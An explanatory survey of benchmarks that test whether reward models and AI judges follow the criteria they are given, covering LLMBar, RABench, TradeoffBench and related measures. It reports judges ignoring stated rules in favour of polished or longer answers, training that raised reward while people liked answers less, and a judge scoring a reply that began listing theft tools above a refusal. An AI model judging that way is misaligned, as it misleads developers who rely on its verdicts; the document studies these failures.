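# Benchmarks for whether reward models and AI judges follow the evaluation criteria they are given

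## Reward models, AI judges and the criteria they are given

A reward model takes a prompt and a candidate answer and returns a number or a written verdict for how good the answer is. To train a chatbot, developers have it write answers, score them with the reward model, and use a training algorithm to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. An AI judge does similar work without special training. It is a general language model prompted to score or compare answers. Both now often receive a criterion, meaning any stated standard for the judgment, from a short principle such as "prefer concise answers" to a list of points that a good medical reply must contain. Since 2023, researchers have built test sets to find out whether models judge answers by the given criterion or by a general sense of which answer looks better.

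### How a reward model learns from choices

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator for this kind of training, set out the usual recipe. A language model writes two answers to each instruction, and a person picks the one they prefer. The record of that choice holds the prompt x, the chosen answer y₁ and the rejected answer y₀. The reward model R gives each answer a number, and training adjusts R until its numbers make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired contests:

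$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_0)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_0))}}$$

The probability that one answer beats the other depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training maximises the sum of the logarithms of the recorded winners' probabilities over all pairs. A model like this, which outputs one number per answer and no written reasoning, is called a scalar reward model.

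The formula does not represent why a person preferred an answer. Suppose ten people compare a long answer with a short one. Seven choose the long answer because they want detail, and three choose the short one because they want brevity. The best fit treats the three minority choices as noise and gives the long answer a lead of ln(7/3), about 0.85 points. The reward model will then score the long answer higher for everybody, including a user who has asked for brevity.

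Once the reward model exists, a developer can use it cheaply, by drawing several answers from the chatbot and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling). Or the developer can train the chatbot itself. The standard algorithm for this, PPO, maximises the average of

$$R(x,y) - \beta \left[\ln \pi(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_0(y \mid x)\right]$$

where π is the probability that the chatbot now gives to the answer and π₀ the probability that it gave before this training began. The first term is the reward and the second is a penalty for drifting away from the chatbot's starting point; β sets the size of the penalty. With human feedback, PPO raised the share of comparisons that Dubois and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model won against an older OpenAI model from 44% to 55%. It also changed the answers in a way that nobody would call an improvement in itself. The starting model wrote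 278 characters on average, and picking the best of 16 by reward pushed that to 570. Crowdworkers and simulated annotators alike leaned towards longer answers, and the reward model passed the taste on. Pushed far enough, the training kept raising the reward while people began to like the answers less.

A generative reward model writes some reasoning or a verdict, then gives a score or a ranking. Its input is also text, so a developer can add a criterion as one more sentence. AI judges work the same way in use. The distinction between the two is loose, but a generative reward model has been trained specifically to evaluate answers. A developer can also add a criterion to the prompt of a scalar reward model. But if that model was trained on plain choices between answers, its training data included few or no cases in which such a sentence changed which answer should win.

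### One answer, two answers or a list

A reward model or AI judge might be given the criterion "prefer concise answers" and three correct answers to the question "How do I keep cut apples from going brown?" Answer A is "Toss them in lemon juice." Answer B gives six methods in 200 words. Answer C recommends lemon juice and adds two sentences on why it works.

Given three answers, A, B and C, a pointwise judge scores each one separately, for example 9 for A, 3 for B and 7 for C. A pairwise judge compares two answers at a time and picks the better one, so it needs three comparisons to find that A beats C, C beats B and A beats B. A listwise judge receives all three at once and ranks them A, C, B. Scalar reward models are pointwise by design, so test sets made of pairs compare their scores. In *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for AI judges, the reward model scores each answer separately, and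 the answer with the higher score counts as its choice.

Pairwise and pointwise judging have different weaknesses. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the study that did most to establish AI judges, notes that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, while pointwise scores can miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise verdicts can also depend on the order in which the answers are shown. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each question and showed them to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. The test was hard, because the answers were sometimes too similar for a person to separate. Still, the prompt had explicitly told the judges not to let the order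 influence them, so the results are a small example of judges failing to follow a stated rule.

### The measures

Every test of a judge needs a gold label, the verdict the benchmark counts as correct. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's verdict matches the gold label. When the model chooses between two responses and ties are excluded, random guessing scores 50% on average.

Position-consistent accuracy is stricter than ordinary accuracy. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the pair counts only if the verdict is right both times. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 50% on ordinary accuracy and zero on position-consistent accuracy. Some papers instead report the average accuracy over the two orders and the rate at which the two verdicts agree. If there are no ties, position-consistent accuracy equals the average accuracy minus half the disagreement rate,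 so an average of 80% with 90% agreement gives 75%. The chance level is 25% for a pairwise judge that guesses independently each time, but 50% for a scalar reward model with random scores, because it scores each answer alone and order cannot affect the result.

The usual measure for rankings is Kendall's tau. It is the number of pairs of answers that the model puts in the same order as the gold ranking, minus the number it reverses, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau ranges from 1 (same order) to −1 (exact reverse). If the gold order for the apples is A, C, B and a judge returns C, A, B, two of the three pairs are right and one is reversed, so tau is 1/3. A judge that favors detailed answers returns B, C, A, which reverses all three pairs and gives a tau of −1.

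F1 suits yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an answer meets one item of a checklist. It combines precision (the share of items marked as met that were actually met) with recall (the share of met items that the judge marked as met), as twice their product divided by their sum. It is useful when one class is much more common than the other. If answers meet 80% of the items, a judge that marks every item as met has an accuracy of 80% and an F1 of 0.89 on "met". Its F1 on "not met" is zero, so it matters whether a paper reports F1 for one class or averages over both.

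Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters after a correction for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. The correction can be large. In *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), two people checked whether each gold ranking in the paper's benchmark was valid. They agreed 89% of the time, but kappa was 0.57. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 74%, which is what one would expect if each checker approved roughly 85% of the rankings regardless of their content.

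### Why the criterion moved into words

The main complaint about preference data is that they record which answer won but not why. Yu and colleagues observe that many public datasets do not document the criteria their annotators used, and that a reward model trained only on outcomes will learn whatever correlates with winning, especially length. In AlpacaFarm, for example, the pool of 13 simulated annotators included one instructed to prefer long answers and another instructed to prefer short ones. Both contributed choices to the same training set, so a reward model fitted to it learns from those choices without access to the instructions behind them.

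Another complaint is that conventional reward models are hard to adapt to different uses. In Yu and colleagues' example, a customer-service bot should be brief and a research assistant thorough. Switching from one to the other requires collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model. With a written criterion, editing a sentence could be enough, but only if the model follows the criterion.

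In an early step, Constitutional AI (2022), researchers at Anthropic wrote a list of principles and had a language model, instead of human labellers, compare answers for harmlessness by those principles. They then trained a reward model on its choices, so the principles shaped the training data but were not in the reward model's input when it scored an answer. SALMON (2023) put the principles in that input, so that a developer could state the standard at the time of scoring. Its makers called this reward model "instructable". Yu and colleagues report that SALMON's makers released neither the reward model's weights nor its synthetic training data, and did not test it systematically on a wide range of new principles. Yu and colleagues built a model and a benchmark, RABench, to fill that gap. Judges that take an explicit rubric also appeared in 2023; *FairJudge* (2026) gives Prometheus and Auto-J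 as examples.

A rubric, a term from education, is a list of grading criteria, each called a rubric item. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Han, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, requires the criteria to be explicit, organised, separable into independent units, and checkable one at a time. It distinguishes analytic rubrics, which give a score on each of several dimensions, from atomic ones, which reduce every item to a yes-or-no question. In one large example, HealthBench (2025), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, nearly ten for each.

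According to the survey's chronology, rubrics served mainly to evaluate finished models until 2023 and became reward signals in 2025 and 2026. When a rubric serves as a reward, a judge decides which of its items an answer meets, a program combines those decisions into a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to score higher. Some recent systems draw the items from one user's past interactions, so the standard is specific to that user. These changes make it more important that judges follow their criteria, because a misapplied item in training repeatedly teaches the chatbot the wrong thing, whereas in an evaluation it makes a reported figure wrong.

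### What agreement with people leaves untested

Meta-evaluation means checking an evaluator against verdicts assumed to be correct. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes the typical procedure, in which researchers compare the judge's verdicts with human ones and report accuracy, a correlation or kappa. AI judges did well in early tests of this kind. In AlpacaFarm, the simulated annotators matched the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another human. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions with votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of the comparisons in which neither side declared a tie, while people agreed with one another on 81%.

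In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, which introduced the LLMBar benchmark, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) doubt that such labels can validate a judge. They cite human agreement of 66% on AlpacaFarm and 63% on MT-Bench, compare both with a chance level of 50%, and conclude that much of the labelling reflects personal taste. That chance level is right for AlpacaFarm but too high for MT-Bench, where the 63% includes ties, so three verdicts were possible and chance is 33%. Without ties, agreement on MT-Bench is the 81% given above, against a chance level of 50%. But 81% somewhat overstates how well people agree, because excluding ties discards about a third of the votes, and those are the close calls. I conclude only that people agree fairly well on MT-Bench when they have a clear favourite.

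The sounder reading is that people agree fairly well on MT-Bench when they have a clear favourite, and less well on AlpacaFarm.

Neither set of verdicts rests on a fixed criterion, which is a bigger problem than noise in the labels. Dubois and colleagues asked crowdworkers to select the output they preferred. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their single measure combines accuracy, relevance and creativity. Their default prompt for AI judges lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail without ranking them, so at least one criterion usually supports whichever of two decent answers the judge picks.

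Better annotators would not fix this. Suppose everyone who reads the answers about apples prefers B, the long one, to A, so the gold label is B. A judge told to prefer concise answers is marked wrong for picking A, even though it followed its instruction. A judge told to prefer detailed answers is marked right for picking B, and so is a judge that ignores its instructions and favours long answers. These last two judges get the same score on every such pair, so adding more pairs would not separate them. To tell them apart, a test has to include cases where the criterion favours one answer and the model's generic preference, the ranking it gives without any criterion, favours the other.

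## What it means for a verdict to follow a criterion

Yu and colleagues describe the task of a principle-following reward model with a scoring function S(P, Q, X), where P is the principle, Q the prompt and X a candidate answer. Let S be the score that P calls for, and let g(Q, X) be generic preference, which does not depend on P. A correct verdict is evidence of following the principle only where S and g disagree, as they do in the apples example when the criterion is concision and generic preference favours the long answer.

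Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, offer a way to see where g comes from. A prompt leaves part of what the user wants unstated. In their model, the value of an answer without that information is its average value over everything the user might have meant, weighted by how likely each possibility is. If each possibility is a criterion, this gives

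$$g(Q,X) = \sum_P p(P \mid Q)\, S(P,Q,X)$$

In the earlier case, seven people out of ten want a long answer and three want a short one. If the long answer leads by one point for the first group and trails by one point for the second, its lead under g is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Pitis and colleagues note that ordinary reward model training does not compute exactly this average, but it also produces a single ranking for all users.

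A judge follows criterion P on a pair of answers if it picks the answer P favours, and would have picked the other if the criterion had favoured that one. It must also keep its verdict when P is reworded without changing its meaning. This definition concerns behaviour, so it can be applied without knowing what happens inside the model. But it depends on what the judge would have done under a different criterion, which a single verdict cannot show. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a framework for auditing rubrics, similarly treats one model given two different rubrics as two different evaluators.

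### How much of the accuracy comes from the criterion

Suppose a benchmark has 100 pairs, each with a stated criterion, and generic preference happens to match the gold label in 80 of them. A judge that never reads the criterion scores 80%. A score of 90% sounds high, but it is only halfway from that baseline to a perfect result. If A is a judge's accuracy and B the criterion-blind baseline, a corrected measure is

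$$\frac{A - B}{1 - B}$$

This calculation is a convenience for this report, not a published standard. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, with the blind baseline B in place of chance agreement. If B is 80%, an accuracy of 80% becomes 0, 90% becomes 0.5 and 100% becomes 1. An accuracy of 70% becomes −0.5, meaning the judge did worse than one that ignores the criterion.

Under strong assumptions, the corrected score is the share of pairs on which a judge follows the criterion. Suppose a judge follows the criterion on a random share q of the pairs, always correctly, and falls back on generic preference for the rest. Its accuracy is A = q + (1 − q)B, and solving for q gives the formula above. Real judges also make mistakes when applying the criterion, and the formula cannot separate those mistakes from cases where they don't apply it. For example, suppose two judges both score 90% on 100 pairs,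 and generic preference is wrong on 20 of them. One judge gets 78 of the 80 easy pairs and 12 of the other 20 right, while the second gets 72 and 18. Both have a corrected score of 0.5, but the second seems to follow the criterion on every pair with a 10% error rate, while the first often falls back on generic preference. Accuracy on the 20 pairs is more informative than the corrected score, if the benchmark's makers can identify those pairs.

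Yu and colleagues' model ordered 81.9% of RABench's pairs correctly (A). When they removed the principles from both training and input, the resulting model ordered 67.4% correctly (B), which gives a corrected score of 0.44. So a model could order about two thirds of the pairs correctly without seeing a principle, even though the benchmark was written to test principles. The baseline is imperfect because removing the principles also changed the training. Deleting them only from the finished model's input would have been a cleaner comparison.

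Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, asked AI judges for scores from 1 to 5, first with a generic request to rate quality, then with the name of a criterion such as coherence, and then with a full definition and a description of each score. Across eight datasets, the average correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's scores and human ratings was 0.414 with the generic request, 0.468 with the name and 0.469 with the full rubric. These averages fit two explanations. The judge may have made little use of the rubric, or people who find a text coherent may tend to rate it highly on everything else, so that the generic score was already close to the right one.

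### Chance levels when the criterion reverses

Reversal pairs remove the need to estimate B. The judge sees the same two answers twice, once with a criterion that favours the first answer and once with one that favours the second. Pitis and colleagues built more than 20,000 examples this way. In one example, the task is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first criterion rewards verified facts about nutrition and history, and the second rewards attention to the economics of the food industry.

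A judge that prefers the same response under both criteria gets exactly one verdict right on every reversal pair, so it scores 50% on single verdicts but never gets both right. Random guessing also scores 50% on single verdicts, but on average it gets both right on a quarter of pairs.

| Judge | Single verdicts right | Pairs right under both criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent and criterion-blind | 50% | 0% |
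| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% |
| Follows the criterion half the time, otherwise uses generic preference | 75% | 50% |
| Always follows the criterion correctly | 100% | 100% |

A result well below 25% in the last column suggests that the judge has a stable preference that the criterion does not change. Scoring single verdicts can also overstate how well a judge follows the criterion, since a judge that ignores it half the time can still score 75%.

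If a benchmark swaps the order of the two answers when it changes the criterion, the correct answer can come first both times, and a judge that always picks the first answer is right both times without reading anything. Keeping the order fixed prevents this.

### Detecting, writing and agreeing

A judge can apply the criterion it was given and still reach the wrong verdict because it cannot detect the relevant property. For example, a judge told to prefer answers under 100 words may miscount a 104-word answer as 97 words. Murugadoss and colleagues suspect that a judge has to be able to solve a problem before it can grade a solution for logical correctness. On that criterion, GPT-4's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.68, compared with 0.34 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the weaker judges mostly gave high scores even to wrong solutions. A judge that was applying the criterion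 but could not recognise correctness could produce the same pattern.

Roy and colleagues describe a judge whose rubric asks for helpful, factual and clear answers. The judge gives a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return window, although the policy allows 30 days. They blame the rubric for being vague, but it already requires answers to be factual, so the judge missed a false statement. A more specific rubric might help the judge catch the error, but the correct verdict would be the same.

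In one part of TradeoffBench, the benchmark Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) present in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, the judge never sees the answers. It receives a list stating, for each of five criteria, which answer wins or that the two are equal. The judge must choose an answer only if it wins on at least one criterion and loses on none, and call the pair undetermined if each answer wins on at least one. The rule forbids going with the majority of the criteria. Six open-weight models, running without extended reasoning, got every clear case right but named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 undetermined pairs. Whenever a model picked the same answer in both orders, that answer had won on the majority of the criteria. Because the list already stated the result for each criterion, these errors were failures to follow the rule. Pan and colleagues also tested three models with reasoning switched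 on and found only two violations in 9,720 judgments.

Following a criterion when judging is also different from following instructions when writing. A judge told to prefer concise answers can explain its choice in 300 words and still give the right verdict, because the criterion applies to the answers, not the explanation. A scalar reward model cannot write at all, but it could still rank answers by concision. Conversely, a chatbot may keep to 50 words when asked, but pick a polished 200-word answer when it is the judge and the same limit is the criterion.

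A judge can follow its criteria correctly and still disagree with a person's preference, even when everyone accepts the criteria. Pan and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which people scored answers on separate criteria and also gave an overall preference. A program applied the same rule as in TradeoffBench to those scores. When it used a person's own scores, 0.6% of its choices across 2,707 comparisons were answers that person had rejected. When it used the average of other people's scores, 28.8% were. The program applied the rule perfectly both times, so the difference came from people's disagreement about how well each answer met the criteria.

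Choosing criteria because they match human preferences also makes for a weaker test of whether a judge follows the criteria it is given. To improve predictions of human preferences, Roy and colleagues keep a criterion only if the answer that people chose scores higher on it in a large enough share of pairs. They note that length and brevity can fail this test, because people choose the longer answer about half the time. Dropping these two makes sense for prediction, but it removes the criteria that most often conflict with a generic preference.

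### Difficult criteria

A criterion can favor the worse answer. Yu and colleagues gave a model the principle of favoring only long answers and ignoring accuracy, and tested it on the hard part of RM-Bench, a reward model benchmark in which correct, concise answers compete with wrong, detailed ones. A judge that follows this principle should pick the wrong answer every time. It would score near zero against RM-Bench's own labels but be perfect by the definition above. The gold label therefore has to come from the criterion the judge received. Yu and colleagues' judge prompt is less strict about this, since it reserves the top score for answers that combine perfect adherence with excellent quality.

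Safety is harder because the same prompt gives the judge two instructions, to place the principle above general preferences and not to endorse harmful content. In Yu and colleagues' published example, the principle asks for gentle teasing and the user asks how to steal a PlayStation. Their model gave 5 to a playful reply that advised against theft, 4 to a joking offer of legal alternatives, 2 to a playful reply that began to list tools for the theft, and 1 to a serious refusal. The judge can give the list of tools a low score and still follow the full criterion, which is the principle with an exception for harm. But the example shows that the exception is unclear, because the model scored the list of tools above the refusal and then placed the refusal higher in its accompanying ranking. Neither order can count as correct until a benchmark states how much harm outweighs how much adherence.

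Some criteria don't specify enough to decide which response is better. Another of Yu and colleagues' principles is "Good responses are preferred." Here S is just g, so no verdict can show whether the judge used the criterion. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a term has several meanings, from vagueness, where the meaning is clear but the boundary is not. "Legitimate viewpoints", a phrase in an OpenAI rubric for detecting political bias, is ambiguous because political traditions understand it differently. "Concise" is vague. Defining terms can remove ambiguity, but borderline cases remain.

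A rubric can also be precise on every point and still leave the winner open. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a user asks how to get to campus. Answer A names two options and mentions the cost. Answer B picks one option and stays within 12 words. The rubric has one item for each of these four qualities and no weights. Write x as +1 for each item that favours A and −1 for each that favours B, and let w be the weights. A's lead is

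$$\sum_k w_k x_k$$

If each of A's two rubric items has a weight of 0.35 and each of B's two has a weight of 0.15, A leads by 0.4, and swapping the weights gives B the same lead. Pan and colleagues call a verdict supported only if every weighting the rubric allows gives the same winner. If the rubric supports no winner, a judge should say so or name the extra assumption it relies on. When they gave GPT-6.1-sol the full text of 400 conflicts of this kind, it left that assumption unstated in 29.8% of them.

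Their analysis helps explain an odd result in Yu and colleagues' work. On the hard part of RM-Bench, asking for "accurate and detailed" answers sometimes worked worse than asking for good ones. One answer in each pair was accurate and the other detailed, so the principle gave no way to choose between them. A version that put correctness first and used detail only to break ties worked much better.

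Harmless rewording should change nothing. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this with judges that read a safety policy and decide whether an AI agent broke it. Replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from" keeps the meaning, while "should avoid" weakens it. Three annotators checked the equivalent versions for six features, including their exceptions and the threshold for a violation. Judges sometimes contradict themselves on an identical prompt, so Weng and colleagues subtracted that noise:

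$$\Delta_{\text{flip}} = P_{\text{flip}} - P_{\text{jitter}}$$

Rewording the policy without changing its meaning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts from four small commercial models, beyond the disagreement between repeated runs of the same prompt. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always towards "safe". Weng and colleagues describe the two effects as comparable in strength, but in their own figures the models responded much more to the real change in policy. For the larger GPT-5.6-sol, equivalent rewording changed no more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did.

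The numbers on a scale can also be part of a criterion's wording. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reports a test in which judges received a scale with its numbers reversed and its descriptions unchanged. After the researchers converted the scores back, agreement with the original verdicts generally fell, and it did not improve in any of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. However, stable verdicts alone are little evidence that a judge follows the criterion, because a judge that ignores the criterion will also give the same verdicts when it is reworded. Weng and colleagues include the strict and lenient policies for this reason.

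### Ways to build the test

In an adversarial pair, the answer that meets the criterion is the one that generic preference would reject. A judge that relies on generic preference should score below 50% on such pairs, as one reward model based on Mistral 7B did on the hard part of RM-Bench, where it scored 35.3%, compared with 87.1% on the easy part. But whoever writes the pairs has to guess what the tested model prefers. If every wrong answer is the longer one, a judge that always picks the shorter answer will score 100%, so the set also needs pairs in which the longer answer is right.

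A judge with a fixed preference, such as for long or short responses, picks the same response under both criteria in a reversal pair, so it gets one verdict wrong. But two criteria with clearly opposite winners may be easy to apply. Pitis and colleagues aimed for valid labels when they had GPT-4 Turbo generate their pairs, and accepted that this would make the right answer rather obvious to a judge that had the context. A high score on such pairs shows that the judge uses the criterion, but not that it can decide close cases.

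In an item-by-item check, the judge decides whether one answer meets one rubric item. *SIGMA* (2026), a training method in which a model grades its own answers, uses a separate call for each item and instructs the judge to ignore every other quality. When several items share a prompt, the verdict on one can change with the others, as *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes. Separate calls address this problem.

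Such checks also need a baseline that ignores the answer. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained classifiers to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of the rubric item alone, and the classifiers beat chance. This could be because some items are harder to meet than others, so they also kept the answer fixed and reversed the item. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, changed its verdict in 16.8% of cases for one set of answers and 32.2% for another, while random verdicts would have changed in half. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be due to the reversed items, which another small model wrote. For example, an answer that gives no dose fails both "recommends a low dose" and "recommends a high dose", so its verdict should stay the same.

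Researchers can add a criterion-blind baseline to any of these designs by running the same judge on the same cases without the criterion. *RubricBench* (2026) tests judges first with no rubric, then with a rubric they wrote themselves, and then with one written by people. A judge that improves only with the human rubric can apply good criteria but struggles to come up with them.

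## Pairs in which the better-looking answer breaks the instruction

Zeng and colleagues released LLMBar in October 2023 to test whether AI judges notice when an attractive answer doesn't follow the user's instruction. Each of its 419 entries has an instruction, two answers and a gold label showing which answer follows the instruction. The answers in the 100 entries of the Natural set come from older preference data. In the 319 entries of the Adversarial set, the wrong answer tends to have a more polished tone or better formatting.

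### Where the pairs come from

Zeng and colleagues sampled pairs for the Natural set from AlpacaFarm and from LLMEval², a collection that merges 15 preference datasets. Many of the original labels reflected only taste. One AlpacaFarm instruction asked for a yes-or-no question, and the label favoured "Did you have lunch today?" over "Did you attend the meeting?" They discarded that pair and repaired others. For example, an instruction to "invert" a sentence about snow on trees was ambiguous, so they rewrote it to ask for a syntactic inversion and supplied a correct answer, "Covered with snow were the trees."

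The Adversarial set has four parts, which differ in how the wrong answer came about. The largest, Neighbor, has 134 pairs and uses a wrong answer that is a good answer to a different question. Given an instruction I from a dataset D, a program looks for the neighbour

$$I' = \underset{I'' \in D,\ \mathrm{sim}(I,I'') < \epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{sim}(I,I'')$$

Here sim measures how close two instructions are in meaning, as the cosine similarity of their vectors from a language model. The program takes the instruction most similar to I among those whose similarity is below the threshold ε. Without the threshold, it would often return a paraphrase of I, and a good answer to a paraphrase is also a good answer to I.

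In an invented example, the instruction is "Name one houseplant that is safe for cats." The dataset also contains "Which houseplant can I keep with a cat?" with a similarity of 0.94, "Why are some houseplants dangerous to cats?" with 0.78, and "Write a poem about rain" with 0.10. If ε is 0.85, the program picks the question about danger. A weak model answers the original instruction with "Spider plant." A stronger source answers the question about danger: "Many common houseplants contain compounds that harm cats. Lilies can cause kidney failure, and dieffenbachia irritates the mouth and throat. If your cat has chewed a plant, call a vet promptly." The judge sees both answers with the original instruction. The second answer is fluent, accurate and informative, but it never names a safe plant.

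In the real set, the weak model was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The stronger answers came with the three datasets. An OpenAI model wrote them for one, people wrote them for another, and ChatGPT wrote them for the third.

In GPTInst (92 pairs), GPT-4 writes the neighbouring instruction, replacing the search, and ChatGPT answers it. For a question about the phrase "smaller fish to fry", GPT-4 substituted "bigger fish to fry", so the wrong answer explains the familiar idiom instead of the one in the question. GPT-4 tended to swap a phrase for a related one, so these pairs are less varied than Neighbor's.

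For GPTOut (47 pairs), Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer the original instruction in a subtly unhelpful way. Most of its attempts were either correct or obviously wrong, and only a small share was usable. One of the answers they kept responds to a request for a nickname with "Nickname". They point out that GPT-4 may have an advantage as a judge on these pairs, since it wrote the wrong answers.

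The last 46 pairs, called Manual, were written by hand. In one, the instruction asks what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The right answer is that there was an independence referendum, and the wrong one is a paragraph about Catalan culture and politics that doesn't mention the referendum. Another instruction asks for a detailed plan for a school science project, and the wrong answer is a well-presented plan for a time machine. Labeling that answer wrong depends as much on common sense about what a student can build as on the wording of the instruction.

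### Keeping the pairs that ChatGPT got wrong

Zeng and colleagues used an adversarial filter to keep only hard candidate pairs. Four ChatGPT-based evaluators from AlpacaFarm judged each pair in both orders, which gave eight verdicts. The researchers dropped every pair with more than four correct verdicts, then checked the rest by hand.

The filter makes ChatGPT look worse than it is. Suppose ChatGPT reliably judges 800 of 1,000 candidates correctly. The filter removes those 800, so ChatGPT scores zero on the remaining 200, although its accuracy on all 1,000 was 80%. Another judge that also gets 200 of the 1,000 wrong would score 100% on the filtered set if it shared none of ChatGPT's mistakes, 50% if it shared half of them, and zero if it shared them all. These judges are equally accurate on the full 1,000, so a ranking on the filtered set depends partly on how many mistakes each judge shares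 with the 2023 version of ChatGPT.

Editing pairs after filtering also makes the filter's results harder to interpret. In one published example, the instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with side 4. The weak model answered 144, and the rival answer gave the general formula, 6s². The researchers noticed that 144 was wrong and changed it to 96 only after the pair had passed the filter. The ChatGPT evaluators had therefore compared a wrong answer with a correct formula, and it was reasonable to prefer the formula. Their votes don't show whether they would have erred on the corrected pair.

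### What the judges scored in 2023

The plain prompt asked the judge to pick the better answer to the instruction without explanation. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Zeng and colleagues report each judge's average accuracy and how often its two verdicts on a pair agreed. If every verdict picks one answer, those two numbers determine the last three columns below.

| Judge, plain prompt | Natural | Adversarial | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Choice changes with order |
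|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 73.1% | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| PaLM 2 | 82.0% | 60.7% | 48% | 27% | 25% |
| Falcon 180B | 76.0% | 47.6% | 17% | 22% | 60% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 77.0% | 32.6% | 20% | 55% | 25% |
| ChatGPT | 79.0% | 32.0% | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

(The last three columns refer to the Adversarial set.)

The Adversarial score is the plain average of the four subset scores, so each Manual pair counts almost three times as much as each Neighbor pair. GPT-4 scored lowest on Neighbor, at 64.2%, and weighting all pairs equally would lower its Adversarial score to about 71%.

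The same judges had scored similarly on older test sets, including MT-Bench, but their scores differed more on LLMBar. A judge that cannot tell which answer follows the instruction should score near 50%, whether it guesses or always picks the answer shown first. Falcon is close to this case, since its choice changed with the order on 60% of the pairs. LLaMA 2 picked the wrong answer in both orders on 55% of pairs, about twice as often as a guesser would. To be wrong that consistently, a judge has to be responding to some feature that is more common in the answers that break the instruction. In this set, that feature is probably surface quality, because the wrong answers were chosen to have more of it.

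The filter explains some of ChatGPT's deficit. LLaMA 2 was not used in the filter but scored almost the same. The two models may tend to prefer the same answers, or LLaMA 2 may have judged such pairs wrongly even without the filter. Scores on the unfiltered candidates could settle this.

The AlpacaFarm reward models are a simpler case because answer order cannot affect their scores. The model trained on simulated annotators' choices scored 68.0% on Natural and 31.1% on Adversarial, and the one trained on human choices scored 70.0% and 38.0%. On Neighbor, the first model got only 24 of 134 pairs right, whereas random guessing would get about 67 and very rarely fewer than 50. Reversing all its verdicts would give 82% accuracy, so its scores did contain information about which answer was right, but they tended to be higher for the wrong one. The simulated annotators may have passed on some of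 ChatGPT's preferences, which would make this model more exposed to the filter. That explanation is harder to apply to the human-trained model.

However, "surface quality" covers several features. The answers in a Neighbor pair can differ in length, fluency and factual accuracy, with one containing a mistake that the researchers had to correct. LLMBar does not vary these features separately, so a low score shows that a model prefers the wrong kind of answer but not which feature causes the preference.

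GPT-4 was about as accurate when it scored the answers as when it chose between them. When it graded each answer alone from 0 to 9, its accuracy was 90.0% on Natural and 74.0% on Adversarial, with ties counted as half right. ChatGPT gave both answers the same grade in 41% to 54% of cases, depending on the subset.

Zeng and colleagues also tested Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model trained to grade by a rubric. They gave it a five-point rubric headed "Does the model follow the instruction honestly?" It scored 47.7% on Adversarial, no better than chance. It gave equal grades to 47% of the pairs, and where the grades differed, it gave the right answer the higher grade slightly less than half the time. Its score rose to 59.7% when it also received a reference answer by GPT-4, which suggests that part of the difficulty was recognising a correct answer.

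### Word counts, bad advice and base 9

GPT-4 did well enough on the main set that Zeng and colleagues built harder sets. The results below use a prompt that tells the judge to prioritize whether an answer carries out the instruction.

The Constraint set has 89 pairs. Each instruction adds a demand about wording, such as using exactly 23 words or avoiding the letter f, and states that this demand outranks factuality, coherence and helpfulness. The weak model's answer happens to meet the demand, and the better-written answer does not. GPT-4 scored 46.6%, ChatGPT 28.1% and PaLM 2 19.1%. These models may have miscounted, or they may have preferred the better-written answer even though they could check the rule. The scores alone cannot show which, but a judge that miscounted at random would score closer to 50% than PaLM 2 did. A judge that was unsure whether an answer met the demand probably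 fell back on its general preference for better writing.

In the Negation set, the instruction asks for an unhelpful answer. A companion set, Normal, uses the same two answers with an instruction that asks for a helpful one, so the correct choice is reversed. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on Negation and 100% on Normal, while LLaMA 2 scored 5.9% and 99.2%. LLaMA 2 picked the helpful answer almost every time under both instructions, a failure that testing on Normal alone would have missed. Its average over the two sets is 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from a judge that picks the same answer each time.

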